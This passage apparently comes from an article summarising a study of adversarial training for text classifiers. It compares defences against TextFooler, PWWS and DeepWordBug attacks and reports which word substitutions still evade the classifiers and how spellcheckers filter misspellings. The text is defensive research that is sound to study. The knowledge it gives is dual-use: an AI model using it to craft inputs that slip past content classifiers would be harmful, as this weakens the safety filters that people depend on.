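| AG News, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| AG News, PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but always less than training on TextFooler. The largest gap was 24 percentage points, for TextFooler on offensive tweets, although the paper's summary gives it as 16.94. Extending the training on misspellings from five passes to 20 did not close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that DeepWordBug's texts cluster in a few parts of the classifier's internal representation, while TextFooler's are more spread out. The classifier therefore has no examples from many of the areas where TextFooler succeeds.

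Training on TextFooler also protected the classifiers against PWWS, which suggests that they learned something about synonym replacement in general. Morris and colleagues found no significant benefit, possibly because they generated TextFooler's texts only once, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues generated new ones for each pass.

The term "realistic" overstates the quality of TextFooler's and PWWS's changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues assume that synonym replacement preserves meaning and grammar and does not arouse suspicion, but their own survey of readers a year later found otherwise. Their experiment is better evidence that classifiers should be trained on the same kind of change as the expected attack. Misspellings may not need such training, since a proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful texts but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. Even the best of the trained classifiers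 mislabelled more than half of the texts under attack.
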